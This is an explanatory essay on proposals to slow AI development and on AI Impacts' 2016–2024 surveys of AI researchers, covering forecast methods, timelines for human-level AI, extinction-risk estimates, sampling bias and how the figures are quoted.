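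Regulators would also have trouble identifying AI projects. Korzekwa noted that a nuclear plant is recognizable early in its construction, while a data center that trains an AI may look just like one that updates a search engine. A taboo like the one on geoengineering may come too late for AI, because many researchers have already invested their careers in it.

He also worried that the world could tolerate few failures of restraint. A country that blocks most nuclear plants avoids most of the waste, but a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, restraint as patchy as the world's restraint on nuclear power would fail. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of holding back, the chance of all ten doing so would be only about 60%.

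That objection is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a delay, because slowing nine developers out of ten could still gain time. Grace suspected that people in the field tend to treat any nonzero force as unlimited, so a rule that doesn't stop every project seems worthless to them. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence.

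The review boards could be a practical model for restricting AI. In a LessWrong discussion of *What we've learned so far from our Technological Temptations project*, a commenter liked that such boards use human judgment and so don't need an exact definition of what they forbid. The commenter added that the members would have to know what to look for, which is a serious problem when developers don't fully understand their own systems.

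### What happens after a pause

Grace thought that even a year or two of delay would be very valuable. Safety researchers would have more time to work, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion could shift quickly, as it did in February 2020. Some people reply that the time would be more useful later, so a careful developer with a limited lead might do best to go as fast as it can until its systems are nearly dangerous, then stop and study them. Grace found this plausible but knew of no decisive analysis.

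Another worry is that a pause would lead to a sudden jump when it ended. If developers stop training larger models but chips keep getting cheaper, an "overhang" of unused computing power builds up. If the computing power a company can afford doubles every year, its first model after a three-year pause could use eight times as much as its last, and people would have to adapt to three years of progress at once. AI Impacts' own measure wouldn't count this as a discontinuity, because the formula subtracts the years since the previous record.

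The forgone technologies give mixed evidence on whether progress builds up during a pause. When countries stopped building reactors, engineers also stopped learning how to build them cheaply. Korzekwa thinks this is partly why nuclear power remains uncompetitive in many places, which suggests that little progress built up during that pause. The number of geoengineering papers, by contrast, grew more than twentyfold within three years of the end of the taboo, although nobody has turned them into a working system. AI would probably resemble nuclear power if a pause stopped experiments and chipmaking as well as the largest training runs. If it stopped only those training runs, developers could keep experimenting and making better chips, and the first model after the pause could be much better than the last one before it.

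## What four surveys of AI researchers found

In its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The case for slowing AI depends partly on both the timing and the danger.

Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reported the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On average, researchers saw an 18.3% chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 10%. They expected machines to have an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042.

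Researchers disagreed about what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In an AI Impacts survey, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

These answers came out 21 months after the survey. The survey took place in the month OpenAI released o1, so respondents had not seen any models from 2025 or 2026.

### Who AI Impacts asked

In 2016, AI Impacts and its academic collaborators wrote to everyone who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. About a fifth replied, 352 people in all, according to Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they’ve created*. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts invited about 4,271 people who had published at the same two conferences (NIPS was by then called NeurIPS) and received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

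For 2023 the project added four venues and got 2,778 respondents. In 2024 it sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Portfolio reports 2,052 responses, or 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts describes the 2024 survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents.

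Publishing at these venues shows that someone does AI research, but not that they have worked on the most capable systems. Leading AI companies now publish less there, so their staff are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample.

The questions have changed much less than the list of venues. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), nearly all its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. But AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, so a change in the answers between rounds doesn't mean that individual researchers changed their minds.

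### Two definitions of human-level AI

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent to questions about either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL).

HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A hospital that kept its human doctors out of habit would therefore not delay HLMI, as long as machines could do the work better and for less money.

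An occupation becomes fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply ...", and full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". The FAOL question includes the same instructions about juries and feasibility. For both milestones, respondents assume that scientific work continues without a major disruption, such as a world war or a global ban on AI research.

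High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) seems at least as demanding as full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Yet respondents in every round predicted that FAOL would arrive decades later than HLMI, which is the clearest sign that question wording affects the answers.

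AI Impacts also varies how it asks for forecasts. Some respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years will pass before the milestone becomes that likely. Others get dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, and say how likely the milestone is by then. AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the question rather than the respondents.

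### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three points on a curve showing how the milestone's probability rises over time. For example, one researcher might put the chance of HLMI at 10% within 7 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 80. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to the three answers to estimate what this person would say about all the other years.

In the earlier analyses this was always a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise toward 100%. One number sets the curve's shape, and a second, the scale, stretches it over a longer or shorter time. The analysts choose the two numbers that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three answers. For the researcher in the example, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 25 years give a curve within one percentage point of all three answers.

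The analysts then average everybody's curves, year by year:

combined probability by year t = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the milestone will have happened by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year in which the combined probability reaches 50%.

This is different from averaging the dates that people give, because one extreme answer can't move the headline date very far. If three researchers expect HLMI to become more likely than not in 10, 30 and 500 years, the average of those dates is 180 years away. But the probabilities they give for HLMI within 30 years might be 95%, 50% and 1%, which average to about 49%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% after slightly more than 30 years.

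The same person strongly affects the later part of the curve. Even when the other two researchers are certain, the combined probability can't reach 80% until the third researcher's probability reaches 40%, which may take centuries. Something like this happened with FAOL in 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts' reanalysis of that year's survey, found that under the usual method the combined forecast reaches 20% in 2051 and 80% only in 2843. For HLMI, the dates are 2031 and 2110.

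The reanalysis also used a different method that combined the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, used more flexible curves, and took the median of people's probabilities instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the 2047 that most people quote from the 2023 survey. Earlier analysts had given that survey's HLMI and FAOL forecasts equal prominence, but the reanalysis found that other people had reported the HLMI forecast of 2047, the earlier of the two, far more widely.

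### The four rounds compared

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Extinction-level risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | Median 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | Median 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The 2016 and 2022 risk figures are for "extremely bad" long-run effects of HLMI, with human extinction as the example. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from a question about extinction or severe disempowerment.

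Sources differ by a year on the 2022 survey's forecast for HLMI. Portfolio gives 2059, but the version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2025 implies 2060, because it describes the 2023 survey's forecast of 2047 as 13 years earlier than the previous one. The 2023 survey's date for FAOL is also slightly uncertain, because the reanalysis produced 2110 using the original method.

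The expected date for HLMI came forward by only one or two years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then came forward by 12 or 13 years in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and by another five in the fourteen months after that. On the combined forecast, HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024.

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which probably explains much of the biggest change. But AI Impacts also tripled the number of venues, so some of the change could have come from asking different kinds of researchers. The later five-year change is smaller but easier to interpret, because the 2023 and 2024 samples came from the same six venues.

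Forecasts for FAOL have changed less regularly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, put an even chance of FAOL about 120 years away, or around 2136. By 2022 that date had moved almost three decades later, while the date for HLMI had moved slightly earlier. The FAOL date then moved 48 years earlier in 2023 and another 18 years earlier in 2024. These shifts may reflect only small changes of opinion, because the forecast probability of FAOL rises so slowly around 50% that a small change in people's probabilities can move the date by decades.

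The gap between the two milestones narrowed from more than a century in 2022 to 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey still find the size of the gap hard to explain.

Researchers also expected some narrower abilities much sooner. In 2023, they gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do several tasks by 2028, such as building a payment-processing website, fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular use) and writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a hit artist's. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. FAOL didn't reach a 10% chance until 2037.

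### How likely researchers think disaster is

AI Impacts asked every respondent to its 2023 survey to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three questions about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The most general question was how likely progress in AI is to lead to either outcome. Another limited this to the next 100 years, and the third concerned people's inability to control advanced AI.

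The word "disempowerment" makes the question broader than extinction, because it includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over their own affairs. The answers therefore can't show how much of the risk comes from extinction alone.

In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general version of the question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer that year was 5% for three of the project's four questions about extinction-level outcomes and 10% for the other.

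The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. In 2024, the analysts pooled the answers to all three questions about extinction or disempowerment. Of the 1,489 people who answered, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The pooled mean was 18.2%.

The median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but this overstates the change, since the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People usually answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few answers change. Only just over half of the pooled 2024 answers were 10% or more. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the pooled median would have dropped below 10%, while the mean would have barely changed.

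A large minority of researchers had already put the risk at 10% or more, and by the end of 2024 about half did. In 2022, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. These figures don't clearly show that concern has risen steadily, since the 2022 figure is within the 2023 range.

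Most researchers expected more good than harm. The median probabilities in 2016 were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for one that is good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to 80% rather than 100% because each is a separate median. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

But many optimists and pessimists saw some chance of the opposite extreme. Of the people who thought good outcomes more likely, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. So a researcher who says that AI will probably go well may still take the arguments for existential risk seriously, and could, for example, assign a 70% chance to good outcomes and 10% to extinction.

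These researchers were still far less worried than people who choose to attend talks about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that, before an event at Harvard University began, the audience's mean answer to a slightly altered version of the general question was 50.5%.

### The intelligence explosion

AI Impacts also asked researchers about the feedback loop that I. J. Good described. Respondents read a short argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, it will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that in less than five years this could make progress more than ten times faster. They then said how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The answers in the 2016 round were:

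| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought the argument was probably wrong, 29% thought it was probably right, and about a fifth thought the odds were about even. Still, few experts would ignore an argument that about half of their colleagues think is at least as likely to be right as wrong.

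Most of the doubters still expected technological progress to accelerate greatly eventually, but over decades. In answer to a related question, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. That expectation is closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's, though thirty years is long even for what Christiano called a slow takeoff.

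Researchers gave these answers in 2016, when AI contributed very little to AI research, so the answers don't reflect newer evidence, such as the productivity gains at Anthropic or the models by Cunningham and colleagues.

### What worries researchers most

In the two most recent rounds, AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Concern about the top-ranked scenarios hardly changed. The PYMNTS news article *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that 86% of respondents in 2023 considered AI-assisted misinformation, such as deepfakes, a matter of substantial or extreme concern. In 2024 it was 83%. The share for large-scale manipulation of public opinion fell from 79% to 77%.

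In 2024, between 69% and 72% of respondents were worried about each of three other scenarios: dangerous groups using AI to get powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations, and AI making economic inequality worse. 46% were substantially or extremely concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

Most of these researchers were therefore more worried about what people would do with AI than about what AI would do by itself. Among the arguments that Grace and Young collected, the researchers' concerns fit better with those about catastrophic tools and about people who use obedient AI to impose their own aims than with the best-known argument, which is about AI agents with harmful goals.

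The low ranking of harmful goals is consistent with the high estimates of extinction risk. The general extinction question has no time limit, while the scenarios cover only thirty years. Respondents may also rate a much less severe scenario as more concerning because it is nearly certain, as with deepfakes, which already exist.

### Safety research and the pace of progress

Researchers agree much more about safety research than about the speed of AI progress. In 2024, 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more or much more priority. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported 70% for 2023.

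Support was much lower in 2016, at 47% according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The same paper reports a separate survey of machine learning researchers, in which 68% wanted more priority for safety. That survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so the two results aren't perfectly comparable. But if they are roughly comparable, most of the increase had happened by 2021, before ChatGPT made advanced AI a public issue. Support has risen by only a few points since then, while the forecast for HLMI has moved earlier by more than fifteen years.

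AI researchers give up very little by supporting safety research, and it may even bring them funding. Some of them could lose their work if progress slowed, and no view on the pace of progress has majority support in the field. The clearest change was in the share who would be most optimistic about "much slower" progress, which rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024. Respondents were asked only which pace would make them most hopeful, not whether they would support a law, a treaty or a pause by their own employer.

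## How much weight the surveys can bear

The best-known estimates from the 2024 survey are a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and a median 10% risk of extinction or something similarly bad. Both depend on how AI Impacts worded its questions and on which researchers chose to answer.

### What the wording changes

The 2023 questionnaire, which was nearly identical to the one from 2024, suggests some reasons for the 56-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people answering about FAOL could allow for wars or bans. Before the FAOL question, they also predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just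 thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

AI Impacts doesn't know how much of the gap these differences explain. It could find out by asking some of the HLMI group to name the hardest task before they answer. Until then, it isn't clear which date is better, because naming a difficult job may make people think more carefully or dwell on one odd exception.

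Asking for years instead of probabilities also has a large effect. In the 2023 survey, people asked when HLMI would become 50% likely gave answers that put that point 17 years away, in about 2040. It was 34 years away, in about 2057, for people asked how likely HLMI was by certain dates. The published date of 2047 combines the two. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, asking for probabilities also produced later dates.

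This is a good reason to distrust the exact date, but it casts less doubt on the change over time, because even the slower group's estimate of 34 years in 2023 was shorter than the 37 years implied by all the answers in 2022.

The extinction questions contain a stranger inconsistency. In 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 5% for the question about AI advances in general and 10% for the one about people being unable to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two versions, but AI Impacts assigned the versions at random. Mentioning a specific danger may make it easier to imagine. The underlying difference could also be small, because medians tend to jump between round numbers.

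Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect in a 2023 study, which AI Impacts discusses in its FAQ on the survey's methods. Some participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower. An effect that large would reduce an estimate of 5% to about 1 in 20 million.

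Grace, who wrote the FAQ, doubted that researchers who answer 5% have a tiny number in mind. Someone who did would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and many people gave 10% or more. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher answers. These are good replies, but it would be better to test the point directly by asking for answers in the "1 in X" format, which none of AI Impacts' three versions of the question does.

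Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. He is right that no single number represents the experts' view. But the surveys better support a claim about a minimum, since at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more on every version of the question in 2023.

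### Who answers

In 2024, 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted responded, down from 15% in 2023. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. About 760 people put the risk at 10% or more in 2024. They were 51% of those who answered but only about 4% of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to, so the response rate alone can't rule out a very large bias.

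AI Impacts tried to limit the problem in several ways. It wrote to every author it could find, paid $50 for a completed survey, and described the topic in 2023 only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. In 2022 AI Impacts also tried different combinations of logos on the invitation, including MIRI's and its own, and the response rates were similar.

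The most persuasive check comes from respondents in 2023 who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were afraid of AI, yet they still gave a median risk of 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, which suggests that AI safety researchers were a small minority.

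This check makes it hard to attribute the 5% median to a few worried enthusiasts. It is less reassuring about the mean, which a small group with very high estimates can raise. It also comes from 2023, when the response rate was higher. But even a considerable bias would leave many researchers concerned. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond in 2024 as everyone else, their true share would be about 34% instead of 51%.

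In the 2023 checks, women were also about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted, so this can't have changed the results much. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also somewhat less likely to respond, and they expected HLMI sooner and gave higher estimates of the risk. Correcting for that would make the results slightly more alarming.

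The surveys probably include too few people from leading AI companies, which may also make the forecasts too late, since academics were the more skeptical group in the interviews by Field and colleagues. The effect on the risk estimates is harder to guess. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, describes video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50% and another at 10% or more. But the interviewers found people through their own contacts, and safety teams were overrepresented.

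### The dispute in Scientific American

In early 2024, several researchers criticized the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from the perspective of people who expect disaster, and he objected to being told to assume that HLMI will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen, and that it drew attention away from more urgent problems.

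Dietterich's point about HLMI applies to only some of the questions. Respondents had to assume HLMI when they judged how good or bad its effects would be. But the questions about extinction or disempowerment concerned "future AI advances", without that assumption, and their medians were just as high. Van Erven is right that the general question specifies no mechanism, but the median was higher for the version that specified one, losing control of AI.

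Other critics noted that AI Impacts has received funding from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replied in the FAQ that funding for such surveys had been easy to find, so the project had little reason to please anyone. She added that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then introduce bias on purpose.

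This is a good answer to the suspicion that AI Impacts slanted the results, but a weaker one to the complaint that people worried about extinction chose the questions. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should cover extinction, and half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation before seeing any mention of it.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, objected to the choice of researchers. AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and she suspected that busy senior people would ignore the invitation, as she had. Adding those conferences would bring in people who study AI's effects on society, though they might have no special insight into when HLMI will arrive.

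Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and wanted funding for research that would do one. Grace largely agrees. In the FAQ she called the forecasts rough estimates that should lead to more dedicated analysis, and said the survey's main value was to disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The results do show that some of them are. None of the critics measured any exaggeration, so the article's title goes further than its evidence.

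### How the task forecasts turned out

Nobody can check the risk estimates yet, but the forecast dates for some individual tasks have passed. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory tries. The dates below are those by which the combined forecasts gave a task a 50% chance of being feasible. For the first two tasks from 2023, the forecast was only that the chance would be at least 50% by 2028.

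| Task | Forecast date and survey | Result by 2026 | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website | By 2028 (2023) | AI agents complete long programming jobs | Probably early |
| Fine-tune a language model | By 2028 (2023) | AI agents do much of the work of AI research | Probably early |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 (2016) | Language models could do this by 2023 | Early |
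| Win the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | About 2050 (2016) | AI reached gold-medal level at the IMO in 2025 | Probably decades early |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 (2016) | The program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 | About on time |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 (2016) | Language models could do this for major languages by about 2023 | About on time |
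| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 (2016) | Robots were still much slower in 2022 | Late |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2049 (2016), after 2036 (2022), about 2030 (2023) | No clear case | Not yet due |

These verdicts are rough because, for example, Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker and the two mathematics contests are different. But researchers were fairly clearly too pessimistic about writing, programming and mathematics, and too optimistic about a robot doing household work. The gold medal at the IMO also came more than a decade earlier than forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected in 2021, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

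Later surveys did not steadily correct the earlier ones. Of the 18 tasks that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares with 2016, researchers went on to give 15 a later date and only three an earlier one. Some of these changes may be sensible, since AI hadn't done several of the tasks by the time people expected. But AI Impacts kept asking about tasks that AI might already have done. Respondents in 2023 still had to give future dates for winning at poker and writing a good school essay, so some of the later dates may only mean that researchers hadn't kept up with work outside their own areas.

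The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has found a similar problem in its own panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concluded from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The panel is a different group of people, but the finding fits the early results in the table. It is reasonable to suspect that AI Impacts' forecasts for mental work are still too late. But HLMI also includes physical tasks, so the laundry result is a reason not to shift the HLMI date by the same amount.

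Even an accurate date for HLMI might be of little use for judging the danger from AI. A reader of AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results objected that AI could kill everyone before it could do every task or every job. That is possible, since an AI system could be dangerous without being good at surgery or folding laundry.

### What other surveys found

The survey that seems to contradict AI Impacts most directly comes from University College London. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyzed answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, which the team counted separately. Malicious use came first, at about 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

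These results are compatible with AI Impacts' figures, since people can worry most about one risk and still think another is real. AI Impacts' own respondents were most concerned about misinformation, yet many of them saw a real risk of extinction or disempowerment.

It is easy to claim too much from either survey. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds in its title that the survey "suggests not", but a question that allows only one main worry can't show that the 97% who didn't name extinction are unconcerned about it. AI Impacts' questions can't show that extinction is what researchers worry about most. O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how varied their concerns are. Their open question is better for learning what people think about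 unprompted, but it can't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is.

The two groups also report different response rates for the London survey. The group that ran it gives 7.6%, which counts everyone who started it. Grace gives 4%, which counts only the answers that the team analyzed. AI Impacts' 15% for 2023 counts anyone who entered an answer, so it is fairer to compare it with about 7.6% than with 4%.

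Other recent surveys found more concern, but about different outcomes. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes an October 2026 poll by the technology news site Cybernews, in which more than four in ten researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. That is close to AI Impacts' 51%, but the poll had only 103 respondents.

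In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. That is eight years later than AI Impacts' date for machines that can do everything, even though the panel's definition of AGI covered only mainly non-physical jobs. The choice of experts and the form of the question can evidently matter more than how demanding the definition is.

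### How people quote the numbers

Many people quote the survey accurately. SMARTmania gives the mean, median, number of answers and response rate for 2024, and mentions disempowerment as well as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the median and mean for 2023, and explains how its own question differed from the survey's.

People citing the surveys often make the mistake of leaving out disempowerment. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". Grace acknowledges that literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind, because some of them wrote in other kinds of disaster.

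The survey's median can also be confused with the 10% in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That figure comes from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. His estimate is much more alarming than the survey's median because it has a time limit and covers only extinction.

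Accounts of the survey's dates have also been misleading. PYMNTS presented the 2023 survey as new when a journal published it two years later, and put only the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in its headline. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, gave the dates for both HLMI and full automation of labor, but wrote that the latter requires economic deployment as well as capability. This is wrong and can't explain the gap between the dates, because both questions told people to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

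Agreement among researchers is also easy to overstate. In his profile of Grace, Pillay wrote that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritize safety research, but only 70% had asked for more of it.

Survey figures can also be mistaken for new evidence when language models repeat them. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question. The median answer was 10%, and the answers varied much less than people's. The researchers warn that the models probably learned their answers partly from published surveys of experts, so a 10% from a language model doesn't independently confirm the 10% from AI researchers.
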